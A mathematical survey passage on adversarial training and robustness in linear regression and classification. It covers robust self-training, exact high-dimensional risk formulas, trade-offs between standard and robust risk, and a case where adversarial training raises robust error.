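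*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) uses the same geometry to explain how a strong model can outperform the weaker model that labelled its training data. It proves that the improvement is at least the disagreement between the two models when the strong model is chosen from a convex set of functions that contains the true function. The paper doesn't discuss robust self-training, but robust self-training fits its conditions, with the standard estimator as the weaker model.

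In the three-parameter example, robust self-training minimises $0.1\,\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$ subject to $\theta_1+\theta_2=1.2$. The solution puts ten times as much weight on the first coefficient as on the second, because a change there alters predictions less:

| Estimator | Parameters | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 1) | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| Augmented | (0.6, 0.6, 1) | 0.176 | 0.176 |
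| Robust self-training | (1.09, 0.11, 1) | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Robust self-training does so well here partly because the true coefficients, 1 and 0.2, happen to be split in a similar way. The theorem guarantees only that its standard risk won't exceed 0.14.

### If the labels are noisy

The theorem assumes noiseless labels, a known $\Sigma$ and exact invariance. Label noise breaks the proof because $\theta^*$ no longer fits the labelled data exactly, so it is no longer in $C$. A simple repair is to stop requiring an exact fit to the labels and keep only the invariance constraints, which $\theta^*$ still satisfies because they don't involve labels. The geometric proof works for any initial estimator, including one fitted to noisy labels.

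Suppose that noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ affects the training label in the example, and that the perturbed copy shares the noisy label. The expected standard risks, with $\Sigma$ having entries 0.1, 1 and 1, are:

| Estimator | Expected standard risk |
|---|---|
| Standard | $0.14+\sigma^2$ |
| Augmented | $0.176+1.40\,\sigma^2$ |
| Robust self-training, exact fit to labels | $0.009+1.13\,\sigma^2$ |
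| Robust self-training, invariance only | $0.024+0.88\,\sigma^2$ |

When robust self-training is required to fit the data exactly, it does worse than the standard estimator once the noise level $\sigma$ exceeds 1. Without that requirement, it does better at every noise level, although it loses some accuracy when there is little noise.

Noise also invalidates the first safety condition. When $\Sigma$ is the identity, the expected risks in the example are $1.04+\sigma^2$ without the extra point and $0.32+1.72\,\sigma^2$ with it, so the point raises the expected risk if $\sigma$ is above 1. Song and colleagues find a similar effect when they pool two datasets with independent noise and fit a minimum-norm interpolator to both. In some cases where the datasets have different true parameters, adding data always hurts if the signal is weak relative to the noise. With a stronger signal, it helps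 as long as the parameters are close enough.

Two papers suggest that data augmentation can also raise the risk. With noisy labels, the risk of minimum-norm regression peaks when the number of parameters is close to the number of training points, and *Gaussian and Non-Gaussian Universality of Data Augmentation* (2022) shows that augmentation can shift this peak. A model that was far from the peak may therefore end up closer to it. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) reports that augmentation can make the risk of minimum-norm regression diverge even if the input distribution is perfectly symmetric under the transformations used.

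### If the unlabelled inputs are limited

Knowing $\Sigma$ amounts to having infinitely many unlabelled inputs. With only $m$ of them, one can replace $\Sigma$ by its sample estimate, and by the geometric argument robust self-training then does not raise the average squared error on those $m$ inputs. For new inputs the guarantee is approximate. If the inputs are normally distributed, $d$ is large and $m=100d$, the estimate gives the average squared size of any linear prediction to within about 20%, so robust self-training can raise the standard risk by a factor of at most about 1.5.

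In Khani and Liang's problem, more than $d$ independent unlabelled inputs are enough. The redundant feature is an exact linear function of the others, so a model without it can reproduce the standard model's predictions perfectly. The generated labels therefore don't conflict with the constraint, so we don't need to know which errors add more to the risk.

Having fewer unlabelled inputs than parameters is more dangerous, because the generated labels then don't determine the parameters in every direction. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analyse repeated self-training in overparameterised regression without any robustness constraint. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model is a minimum-norm fit to the previous model's predictions on fresh inputs. Each round projects the parameters onto the span of the fresh inputs, which removes some noise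 but also some signal.

Their formulas give the size of both effects when inputs vary much more in one direction than in all others. Suppose the variance in that direction is 25 times the variance in any other, $\theta^*$ has length 1 and points in that direction, and each round uses half as many inputs as there are parameters. If the original labels have a noise variance of 1, one round of self-training lowers the standard risk from 1.07 to 0.69. If the labels have no noise, it raises the risk from 0.07 to 0.19. The robust self-training theorem assumes noiseless labels, and a shortage of unlabelled inputs does the most damage in that setting because there is no noise to remove. Robust self-training should prevent some of this loss because it keeps the labelled data as constraints.

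### If the invariance is only approximate

When a perturbation slightly changes the true target, $\theta^*$ again lies outside $C$. Let $b$ be the lowest standard risk of any vector in $C$, and let $\theta_C$ be the vector that attains it. Because $C$ is flat, the risk of the robust self-training estimator is $b$ plus its squared $\Sigma$-weighted distance from $\theta_C$. Projecting onto a flat set cannot lengthen distances, so

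$$R_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})\le R_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})+b.$$

A small violation of the invariance can therefore raise the standard risk only slightly. But the robust risk no longer equals the standard risk, because the adversary can now change the target without changing the prediction.

For convex sets in general, Charikar and colleagues prove a looser bound that allows for finitely many inputs and a truth slightly outside the set. The bound applies to bounded functions, and its sampling error shrinks only like $m^{-1/4}$ for $m$ inputs, so it is informative only with a lot of data. The projection argument also requires the set of predictors to be convex, which is a stronger condition than a convex training loss. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) points out that classifiers typically violate this condition, because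 the softmax function, which converts a model's scores into probabilities, makes the set of possible predictors non-convex.

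## High-dimensional linear regression: exact formulas for both risks

In the minimum-norm problem, the perturbations left the true target unchanged, so a large enough sample would have removed any harm. Javanmard and colleagues study an adversary who can move the input in any direction, so accuracy and robustness conflict in addition to the effects of limited data. They calculate both risks of adversarial training exactly, in the limit where the number of samples $n$ and the number of dimensions $d$ grow in proportion. One can then compare the effects of the conflict and of the sample size at any ratio $n/d$.

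Each input has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and its target is $y=x^\top\theta^*+w$, where $w$ is normal noise. The adversary may move an input by a Euclidean distance up to $\epsilon$. The squared length of $\theta^*$ is $dV^2$ and the noise variance is $d\sigma^2$, so signal and noise stay comparable as $d$ grows. Squared errors then grow with $d$, and Javanmard and colleagues divide both risks by $d$.

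### Two numbers determine both risks

On a fresh input, the residual $y-x^\top\theta=x^\top(\theta^*-\theta)+w$ is normal with mean zero. Its variance, divided by $d$, is the standard risk:

$$R_{\text{std}}(\theta)=\sigma^2+\frac{\|\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2}{d}.$$

The worst perturbation adds $\epsilon\|\theta\|_2$ to the absolute residual, as the closed-form inner maximum shows. The average absolute value of a normal number is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.798$ times its standard deviation. Squaring the enlarged residual and averaging therefore gives

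$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)=R_{\text{std}}(\theta)+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\epsilon L\sqrt{R_{\text{std}}(\theta)}+\epsilon^2L^2,\qquad L=\frac{\|\theta\|_2}{\sqrt d}.$$

Both risks depend on $\theta$ only through its length and its distance from $\theta^*$. Reducing the distance lowers both risks, but reducing the length lowers only the robust risk.

### The best possible trade-off

Of all vectors with a given length, no longer than $\theta^*$, the one closest to $\theta^*$ points in the same direction. The best trade-offs between the two risks are therefore the vectors $a\theta^*$ with $a$ between 0 and 1. Javanmard and colleagues reach the same conclusion by minimising weighted sums of the two risks. Because both risks are convex in $\theta$, this method finds every point on the best trade-off curve.

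Take $\sigma=V=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the values they use in their main plot, and let $a=0.8$. The distance term is $(1-0.8)^2=0.04$, so the standard risk is 1.04. The length $L$ is 0.8, and the robust risk is

$$1.04+2\times0.798\times0.5\times0.8\times\sqrt{1.04}+0.25\times0.64\approx1.85.$$

| Shrinkage factor $a$ | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
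| 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| 0.517 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shrinking the true parameters by a fifth raises the standard risk by 4% and lowers the robust risk by almost 10%. The first reductions in robust risk add the least standard risk, because the standard risk rises with the square of $1-a$ while the robust risk initially falls in proportion to $1-a$. Reducing $a$ below about 0.517 raises both risks, so the best trade-off curve ends there.

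An adversary with radius 0.5 moves the input along $\theta$, the only direction that affects the prediction. An unperturbed input's component in that direction is standard normal, so the adversary can shift it by half a standard deviation. That is a substantial change, even though the radius is small compared with the input's typical length of $\sqrt d$, or about 32 when $d=1000$. If the radius exceeds $\sqrt\pi/2\approx0.89$, the most robust linear model is $\theta=0$, which ignores the input.

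### Why unlimited data does not remove the trade-off

The two risk formulas do not depend on a sample, so the curve also limits a learner with infinite data. The conflict persists because the Euclidean ball includes inconsistent perturbations, which change the true target. If the adversary could move inputs only at right angles to $\theta^*$, the curve would reduce to a single point.

Inconsistent perturbations do not always create a trade-off between the two risks, however. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, measure robust risk against the noiseless target $x^\top\theta^*$, which amounts to setting $\sigma=0$ in the formulas above. For independent inputs of equal variance, they find that $\theta^*$ has the lowest robust risk at every radius up to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, so there is no trade-off at a radius of 0.5.

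To see why the noise matters, shrink $\theta^*$ by a small fraction $t$. Without noise, the robust risk divided by $V^2$ is

$$t^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\epsilon\,t(1-t)+\epsilon^2(1-t)^2.$$

For small $t$, this changes by about $2\epsilon(\sqrt{2/\pi}-\epsilon)\,t$, an increase when $\epsilon$ is below 0.80. Shrinking creates residuals where there were none, and the adversary enlarges them. With label noise, residuals already exist, so a little shrinking hardly adds to them but still reduces the adversary's effect on every prediction. The permanent trade-off at small radii in Javanmard and colleagues' setting therefore depends on both label noise and perturbations that change the target.

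### From a random matrix to five numbers

The best curve says what is achievable, but not what adversarial training achieves on $n$ samples. For that one needs the distance and length of the vector $\hat\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-x_i^\top\theta|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2.$$

This vector has no closed form and depends on all $nd$ entries of the data matrix $X$. Javanmard and colleagues derive its distance and length in the limit without finding the vector itself.

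They begin by making the data matrix appear in a single simple term. Let $z=(\theta-\theta^*)/\sqrt d$, so that $\|z\|_2^2$ is the excess standard risk. Then treat the scaled residuals as a separate vector $v$ and enforce the equation $v=w/\sqrt d-Xz$ with multipliers $u$, where $w$ now collects the noise in all $n$ targets. Up to scaling, the training problem becomes

$$\min_z\max_u\; u^\top Xz+\psi(z,u),$$

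where $\psi$ contains the loss, the noise and the minimisation over $v$, but not $X$.

The next step uses the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi developed in 2015 from an inequality that Yehoram Gordon published in 1988. The theorem applies when the entries of $X$ are independent standard normal numbers. It says that in the limit, one may study a simpler problem instead:

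$$\min_z\max_u\; \|z\|_2\,g^\top u+\|u\|_2\,h^\top z+\psi(z,u).$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are vectors of $n$ and $d$ independent standard normal numbers. If the length of the minimising $z$ in the simpler problem converges to some value, the length of the minimising $z$ in the original converges to the same value. With $d=1000$ and $n=2000$, the simpler problem has three thousand random numbers instead of two million.

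The simpler problem is easier because it separates directions from lengths. For a given length of $u$, the best direction is the one that lines up with the vector multiplying it, and the same is true of $z$. After these directions have been optimised, $g$ and $h$ matter only through averages such as $\|h\|_2^2/d$, which approaches 1. What remains is a problem in five ordinary numbers:

- $\alpha$, the length of $z$
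- $\beta$, the length of $u$
- $\gamma$, the length of a further multiplier vector that the loss requires
- $\tau_g$ and $\tau_h$, two helper variables that turn lengths into squared lengths, through the identity $\|a\|=\min_{\tau>0}\big(\|a\|^2/2\tau+\tau/2\big)$.

The objective depends only on these numbers and on $n/d$, $\sigma$, $V$ and $\epsilon$. Its solution gives a limiting standard risk of $\sigma^2+\alpha^2$, and another formula gives the length of $\hat\theta$ and hence the robust risk. Both risks can therefore be found with a short computation instead of thousands of simulated training runs.

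### Where the proof needs convexity

Gordon's inequality does not require convexity, but it shows only that the minimum of the original problem is unlikely to be much lower than that of the simpler problem. To show that it is also unlikely to be much higher, we apply the same inequality with the roles of $z$ and $u$ exchanged. This works only if the order of the minimum and maximum does not affect the value, which is guaranteed on bounded sets when $\psi$ is convex in $z$ and concave in $u$. The convexity of the robust loss in $\theta$ provides the required property.

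Removing the variables one at a time also requires exchanging minima and maxima. This is difficult to justify in the simpler problem, because the term $\|u\|_2\,h^\top z$ is not concave in $u$ when $h^\top z$ is positive. Javanmard and colleagues justify the exchange using the original problem, which is convex in the variables being minimised and concave in those being maximised.

Convexity also makes the limiting distance from $\theta^*$ unique, because the five-number objective is strictly convex in $\alpha$ once the other variables have been optimised. Convex functions that converge at each point converge uniformly on bounded sets, which ensures that their minimisers converge too.

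The argument fails for deep networks for two reasons. First, the theorem describes the global minimum of the training loss, but a deep network's loss is not convex in the weights and might have many minima with different risks. Second, the hidden layers transform the data, so the data matrix no longer enters through a single term $u^\top Xz$.

### Adversarial training at different sample sizes

Solving the limiting equations for $\sigma=V=1$, with a radius of 0.5 in both training and testing, gives the following risks. "Ordinary" means least squares, or the minimum-norm interpolator when $n<d$.

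| $n/d$ | Standard risk, ordinary | Standard risk, adversarial | Robust risk, ordinary | Robust risk, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 4.42 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.05 | 1.76 |

Adversarial training lowers both risks when there are few samples, but with many samples it lowers the robust risk and raises the standard risk. This is the opposite of the staircase problem, where adversarial training hurt when there were few samples. In linear regression, the penalty on the length of $\theta$ helps when the estimate is noisy but raises the standard risk once the estimate is good.

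Javanmard and colleagues run simulations with $d=1000$, training by gradient descent at a range of radii and measuring the robust risk at radius 0.5 each time. The results lie close to the theoretical curves, even though the theory describes an infinite limit. As $n/d$ grows, these curves approach the best trade-off, and a theorem shows that every point on the best curve is attained in the limit by some training radius. For example, a radius of about 0.23 produces the shrinkage factor of 0.8 worked out above. With enough data, any increase in standard risk from adversarial training therefore comes entirely from the conflict between the objectives.

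For $n>d$ there is also an explicit formula for small radii. With $\sigma=V=1$ and $k=n/d$, the standard risk is

$$\frac{k}{k-1}-2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\frac{k}{(k-1)^2}\,\epsilon+O(\epsilon^2).$$

The coefficient of $\epsilon$ is always negative, so a sufficiently small radius lowers the standard risk at any finite sample size. But this benefit shrinks quickly as $n/d$ grows. The coefficient is about $-3.2$ at $n/d=2$ and only $-0.2$ at $n/d=10$, where the standard risk starts to rise at a radius of about 0.15.

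A rough calculation explains the turning point. At $n/d=10$, least squares has an excess risk of 0.111, all of it from noise in the estimate. Multiplying the estimate by $a$ changes the excess to $(1-a)^2+0.111a^2$, which has a minimum of 0.100 at $a=0.9$. With unlimited data, a training radius of 0.12 shrinks the parameters by 10%, so one would expect adversarial training to start doing harm at a slightly larger radius. The standard risk falls only from 1.11 to about 1.10 at first, but is 1.25 at a radius of 0.5.

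Gradient descent can fail to converge in this model even though the robust loss is convex. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, point out that the loss has a kink at $\theta=0$. With unlimited data, the minimum in their example lies at the kink for any attack radius above about 1.2, and gradient descent with a fixed step size can keep jumping over it. In their simulation with $d=10$, $n=1000$ and $\epsilon=3$, the loss kept fluctuating until they smoothed the attack.

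### Double descent under adversarial training

Double descent is a pattern in which the test error rises as a model gains parameters, peaks where the model can only just fit all its training data, and then falls again. In this problem with $\sigma=V=1$, ordinary training has a standard risk of $n/(n-d)$ when $d<n$, and of

$$1+\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)+\frac{n}{d-n}$$

when $d>n$. The risk is 1.11 at $d/n=0.1$, infinite at $d=n$, and 2.5 at $d/n=2$, and it then falls towards 2, the risk of always predicting zero. The initial descent that usually precedes the peak is missing, because the model contains the true function at every $d$ and extra parameters only add noise. The lowest risk therefore occurs when there are far fewer parameters than samples.

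The peak persists under adversarial training. Javanmard and colleagues find that it stays near $d=n$ for small radii and moves to larger values of $d/n$ as the radius grows. They don't explain the shift, but the form of the loss may explain it. An ordinary model with $d$ close to $n$ needs a very long parameter vector to fit every noisy target. The robust loss penalises length, so minimising it leaves many targets unfitted when $d$ is close to $n$. Fitting nearly all of them lowers the robust loss only when extra dimensions allow a shorter vector to do it.

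The term $2\epsilon|y-x^\top\theta|\,\|\theta\|_2$ in the loss encourages exact fits, much as the Lasso encourages exact zeros. In the table's $n/d=0.5$ row, the adversarially trained model fits about 87% of the unperturbed training targets exactly, which explains why its risks are so close to those of the interpolator. At $n/d=2$ it fits only about 8% exactly.

### Other norms and unequal variances

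Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, allow any covariance $\Sigma$ and any norm for the perturbation. They drop the division by $d$ and let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance itself. The robust risk then has the same form as before, with the dual norm in place of the Euclidean length:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)=R_{\text{std}}(\theta)+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\epsilon\|\theta\|_*\sqrt{R_{\text{std}}(\theta)}+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2,$$

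$$R_{\text{std}}(\theta)=\sigma^2+(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^*).$$

The best compromises are in general no longer shrunken copies of $\theta^*$, and Dohmatob and Scetbon say that methods based on Gordon's inequality don't produce analytic results in this wider setting. They settle for an approximation, the vector that minimises

$$(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^*)+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2.$$

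Dropping the middle term of the robust risk lowers it by a factor of at most $1+\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx1.8$, because $2ab\le a^2+b^2$. The vector that minimises the remaining terms therefore has a robust risk at most 1.8 times the lowest possible. In the Euclidean example with $\epsilon=0.5$, this vector is $\theta^*/(1+\epsilon^2)=0.8\,\theta^*$, and its robust risk of 1.85 is only 5% above the minimum of 1.76.

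Against a maximum-norm adversary, the same method can change the direction of $\theta$. With equal variances, it moves the coefficients towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero, much like the best robust classifier for Gaussian clusters.

The choice of norm can make the conflict much more severe. Suppose there are 10,000 independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the noiseless target is the sum of the first 1,000, so its variance is 0.1. An adversary who moves each input by 0.001, a tenth of its standard deviation, can shift the true model's prediction by $1000\times0.001=1$. The true model's robust risk is therefore 1, ten times that of a model that always predicts zero. The risk is this large because the adversary's shifts all add up in the same direction, while the natural variations of the inputs mostly cancel.

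Unequal variances matter even for Euclidean perturbations. Dohmatob and Scetbon let the variance in the $k$th direction fall like $k^{-b}$, with $b>1$, and the squared coefficient of $\theta^*$ in that direction fall like $k^{-c}$. If $c>1$, the length of $\theta^*$ stays bounded as $d$ grows, and the true model is about as robust as any other. If $c\le1$, the length grows without limit while the target's variance stays bounded, so small perturbations ruin the true model even though other models can withstand them. Least-squares fits with $d=10{,}000$ also change at $c=1$, because they approach the true model, and its robustness, as $n$ grows.

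They describe the case $c>1$ as one where robustness requires no sacrifice of accuracy, but that holds only up to a constant factor. In the equal-variance example, the true model's robust risk of 2.05 is 16% above the best possible 1.76, a gap small enough to fall within that factor. Their analysis also covers only the best achievable risks, not the risks adversarial training reaches with a given number of samples.

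### Using what is known about the true parameters

Adversarial training in its basic form takes no advantage of prior knowledge, such as that most coefficients are zero. Xing and colleagues propose a procedure that does. They show that with a Euclidean adversary and any covariance, the most robust vector has the form of a ridge regression solution,

$$(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\theta^*,$$

with a $\lambda$ that depends on $\epsilon$, $\Sigma$ and $\theta^*$. This shrinks $\theta^*$ most in the directions where inputs vary least. Their method first estimates $\theta^*$ and $\Sigma$ by standard means and then inserts the estimates into the formula. If $\theta^*$ is sparse, the Lasso can provide the initial estimate, although the robust vector generally won't be sparse itself.

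Some of the difficulty remains even without label noise. Ordinary least squares then recovers $\theta^*$ exactly from $d$ independent inputs, but the most robust vector also depends on $\Sigma$, which one must learn from the inputs. Xing and colleagues prove that, without sparsity, the worst-case expected squared error of any estimator of this vector is at least of order $d\|\theta^*\|_2^2/n$. If $\theta^*$ has only $s$ nonzero coefficients and the inputs' correlations fade with distance, the lower bound is much smaller, and their two-stage estimator converges at the optimal rate. Unlabelled inputs help here too, since learning $\Sigma$ doesn't require labels.

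Sparsity matters most when $d$ is much larger than $n$. Xing and colleagues (2021) let $d/n$ grow without limit and find that adversarial training drives its training loss to zero, while its robust risk approaches that of a model that always predicts zero. If $\theta^*$ is sparse enough, adding a Lasso penalty to the robust loss makes the robust risk converge to the best possible value instead.

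## Linear classification with few samples: adversarial training that raises robust error

In the regression examples above, adversarial training lowered the robust risk even when it raised the standard risk. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, construct a classification problem where adversarial training raises the robust error. Some linear classifier has zero standard error and zero robust error, so conflicting objectives can't explain the result. Standard and adversarial training both have exact solutions, which rules out a failed optimiser. Adversarial training raises the robust error here because the sample is small and the attack targets the only useful feature.

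### One useful coordinate

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x=\big(y\,\tfrac r2,\ \tilde x\big),$$

where $\tilde x$ consists of $d-1$ independent normal numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first coordinate carries the label, and $r$ is the distance between the two classes along it. The other coordinates are pure noise. The sample size $n$ is smaller than $d-1$.

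The adversary may change only the first coordinate, by up to $\epsilon$. Clarysse and colleagues call this a directed attack because it is aimed at reducing the information about the class. A practical example is a sticker that covers part of a stop sign but leaves it recognisable. If $\epsilon<r/2$, the first coordinate keeps its sign and the true label doesn't change, so the perturbation is consistent. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate, $\theta^*=(1,0,\dots,0)$, then has zero standard error and zero robust error.

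### The robust max-margin classifier

With so few examples, many linear classifiers separate the training data perfectly. Clarysse and colleagues study the robust max-margin classifier, which gradient descent on the robust logistic loss approaches in direction. Among vectors $\theta$ of length 1, it has the largest value of

$$\min_i\ \min_{|\beta|\le\epsilon_{\text{tr}}}\ y_i\,\theta^\top(x_i+\beta e_1),$$

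where $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$ is the training radius and $e_1$ is the unit vector along the first coordinate. Setting $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}=0$ gives standard training.

To find the solution, write $\theta=(a,\,b\,u)$, where $a$ is the weight on the signal, $u$ is a unit vector in the noise coordinates, and $a^2+b^2=1$. The worst perturbation moves every example towards the other class by $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$, so for positive $a$ the smallest margin is

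$$a\Big(\frac r2-\epsilon_{\text{tr}}\Big)+b\,\min_i y_i\,u^\top\tilde x_i.$$

The best $u$ is the direction that separates the training examples most widely using noise alone. Let $\gamma$ be the margin that it achieves. The expression becomes $a(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{tr}})+b\gamma$, which is largest when $(a,b)$ points in the same direction as $(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{tr}},\,\gamma)$. The solution is therefore

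$$\hat\theta=\frac{\big(r-2\epsilon_{\text{tr}},\ 2\gamma u\big)}{\sqrt{(r-2\epsilon_{\text{tr}})^2+4\gamma^2}}.$$

Before normalisation, the signal weight is $r-2\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$, while the noise weights don't depend on the training radius. Adversarial training therefore moves weight from the only useful coordinate to the noise coordinates.

A small sample makes $\gamma$ large. Noise vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the label-weighted sum $\sum_j y_j\tilde x_j$ has a product of about $\sigma^2(d-1)$ with each $y_i\tilde x_i$. The length of the sum is about $\sigma\sqrt{n(d-1)}$. Dividing one by the other gives

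$$\gamma\approx\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n}}.$$

On a new input, the noise no longer lines up with the label. If the adversary has radius $\epsilon_{\text{te}}<r/2$ at test time, the margin after the attack is normal with mean $a(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{te}})$ and standard deviation $b\sigma$. With $\bar\Phi(t)$ again the probability that a standard normal number exceeds $t$,

$$\text{robust error}=\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{tr}})(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{te}})}{\sigma\gamma}\right).$$

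### An example with 50 training points

Let $r=12$, $\sigma=1$, $d=1000$ and $n=50$, with a radius of 4.5 in both training and testing. The approximation above gives $\gamma\approx\sqrt{999/50}\approx4.47$. After standard training, the robust error is $\bar\Phi(6\times1.5/4.47)=\bar\Phi(2.01)$, or about 2%. Adversarial training raises it to $\bar\Phi(1.5\times1.5/4.47)=\bar\Phi(0.50)$, or about 31%.

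| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the signal, $a$ | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Weight on the noise direction, $b$ | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Smallest training margin after the attack | 3.87 | 4.71 |
| Mean margin on new inputs after the attack | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| Standard error | almost 0% | 2.2% |
| Robust error | 2.2% | 31% |

Both classifiers classify every training example correctly, even under attack. Adversarial training achieves a larger worst-case training margin, as intended, but does so by relying on noise that happens to match the training labels.

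Clarysse and colleagues explain this geometrically. Training against the directed attack is the same as standard training after moving every point towards the true boundary. This shrinks the gap between the classes along the signal from 12 to 3, but leaves the points just as far apart in the noise directions. The boundary with the widest margin therefore tilts further from the true one, by 71 degrees in adversarial training compared with 37 degrees in standard training.

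### What the theorem guarantees

The first of two results in the paper's Theorem 3.1 is that if $n<d-1$ and $\epsilon_{\text{te}}<r/2$, the robust error rises strictly with the training radius, with probability one over the training sample. This follows from the formula, since $\gamma$ is positive and does not depend on $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$. The result also covers $\epsilon_{\text{te}}=0$, so the standard error rises too.

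The second part bounds the increase from below without knowledge of $\gamma$. Let $\varphi=\sigma\gamma/(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{te}})$, so that the robust error is $\bar\Phi\big((r/2-\epsilon_{\text{tr}})/\varphi\big)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $\varphi$ lies between the two values

$$\varphi_{\min},\,\varphi_{\max}=\frac{\sigma^2}{r/2-\epsilon_{\text{te}}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}n}\mp\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}n}\Big)\right),$$

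and adversarial training raises the robust error by at least

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{r/2-\min\{\epsilon_{\text{tr}},\epsilon^*\}}{\varphi_{\min}}\right)-\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{r/2}{\varphi_{\min}}\right),\qquad \epsilon^*=\frac r2-\frac{\varphi_{\max}}{\sqrt2}.$$

The paper has $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$ in the first expression, but the two are equal when $\sigma=1$. The range for $\varphi$ comes from standard bounds on the singular values of a random matrix, which limit how well noise can separate the data.

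For the example with $\delta=5\%$, this bound guarantees an increase of about 9 percentage points. However, the proof omits a factor of 2 in the exponent of the normal density. Correcting this changes $\epsilon^*$ to $r/2-\varphi_{\max}$ and lowers the guarantee to about 3 points. Inserting the range for $\varphi$ directly into the exact formula gives a tighter bound, which guarantees an increase of at least 23 points with the same probability.

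### Standard error and susceptibility

Clarysse and colleagues split the robust error much as Zhang and colleagues do, but replace the boundary error with the susceptibility, the share of all inputs whose prediction the adversary can change. This share includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so

$$\text{robust error}\le\text{standard error}+\text{susceptibility}.$$

Clarysse and colleagues add in the version published in 2023 that the robust error of this linear model is at least the standard error plus half the susceptibility. Margins are positive on average, so at least half of the inputs close enough to the boundary to be susceptible are classified correctly.

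They attribute the harm to a standard error that rises by more than the susceptibility falls. Their own formula supports this only in some cases. With $k=(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{tr}})/(\sigma\gamma)$, it is

$$\text{susceptibility}=\bar\Phi\big((r/2-\epsilon_{\text{te}})\,k\big)-\bar\Phi\big((r/2+\epsilon_{\text{te}})\,k\big).$$

In the example with $r=12$, susceptibility rises from 2.2% to 31%, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in robust error. Reducing the signal weight weakens the attack and the signal by the same factor, and the noise then lets the adversary change the prediction on more inputs. Susceptibility falls only once the classifier relies so little on the signal that altering it rarely changes the prediction.

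Their appendix includes a case of this kind, with $r=6$, a test radius of 2.5, and the same $d$, $n$ and $\sigma$. The formulas give:

| Training radius | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 37% | 37% |
| 1.2 | 11% | 41% | 42% |
| 2.5 | 37% | 21% | 48% |

Here the susceptibility first rises slightly and then falls sharply, while the standard error rises throughout. As the training radius approaches $r/2$, the classifier stops using the signal, so its susceptibility falls to zero and its accuracy falls to chance.

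### Attacks with other shapes

The perturbation set in this problem reveals which coordinate matters, because the adversary can change only that one. A corollary removes this hint by allowing any perturbation whose entries have absolute values summing to at most $\epsilon$, known as an L1 attack. The most damaging L1 attack puts all of $\epsilon$ on the coordinate with the largest weight. If that is the signal coordinate, the L1 attack is identical to the directed attack and the same formulas apply.

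Clarysse and colleagues state the corollary for every radius below $r/2$, but it fails close to that limit. Near $r/2$, the directed solution has almost no weight on the signal, so an L1 adversary would attack a noise coordinate instead. In the 50-point example, the largest noise weight exceeds the signal weight once the training radius reaches about 5.5, so the corollary holds at 4.5.

Other attacks don't have this effect. An attack within a Euclidean ball lowers the margin of every unit vector by the same amount, so adversarial training returns the same classifier as standard training, provided the radius is smaller than the standard margin. A maximum-norm attack can help. With 50 examples, the label-weighted mean of the noise rarely has a coordinate larger than 0.6, and an adversary with that radius can cancel this mean, as in the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues. No direction in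 the noise then separates the classes, so adversarial training returns $\theta^*$ exactly.

This agrees with an early result that Tsipras and colleagues report for linear classifiers on a two-class version of MNIST. Maximum-norm adversarial training raised robust test accuracy from 14.95% to 74.65%. (One of their figures for the adversarially trained model must be wrong, because they list its standard test accuracy as 70.05%, and robust accuracy can't be higher than standard accuracy.)

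Whether a directed attack counts as consistent depends on the definition. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) defines a consistent attack as one that leaves the true score $x^\top\theta^*$ unchanged, not only its sign. In a linear model, such an attack must be perpendicular to $\theta^*$, which excludes directed attacks. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of robust error can therefore miss some attacks that preserve the label.

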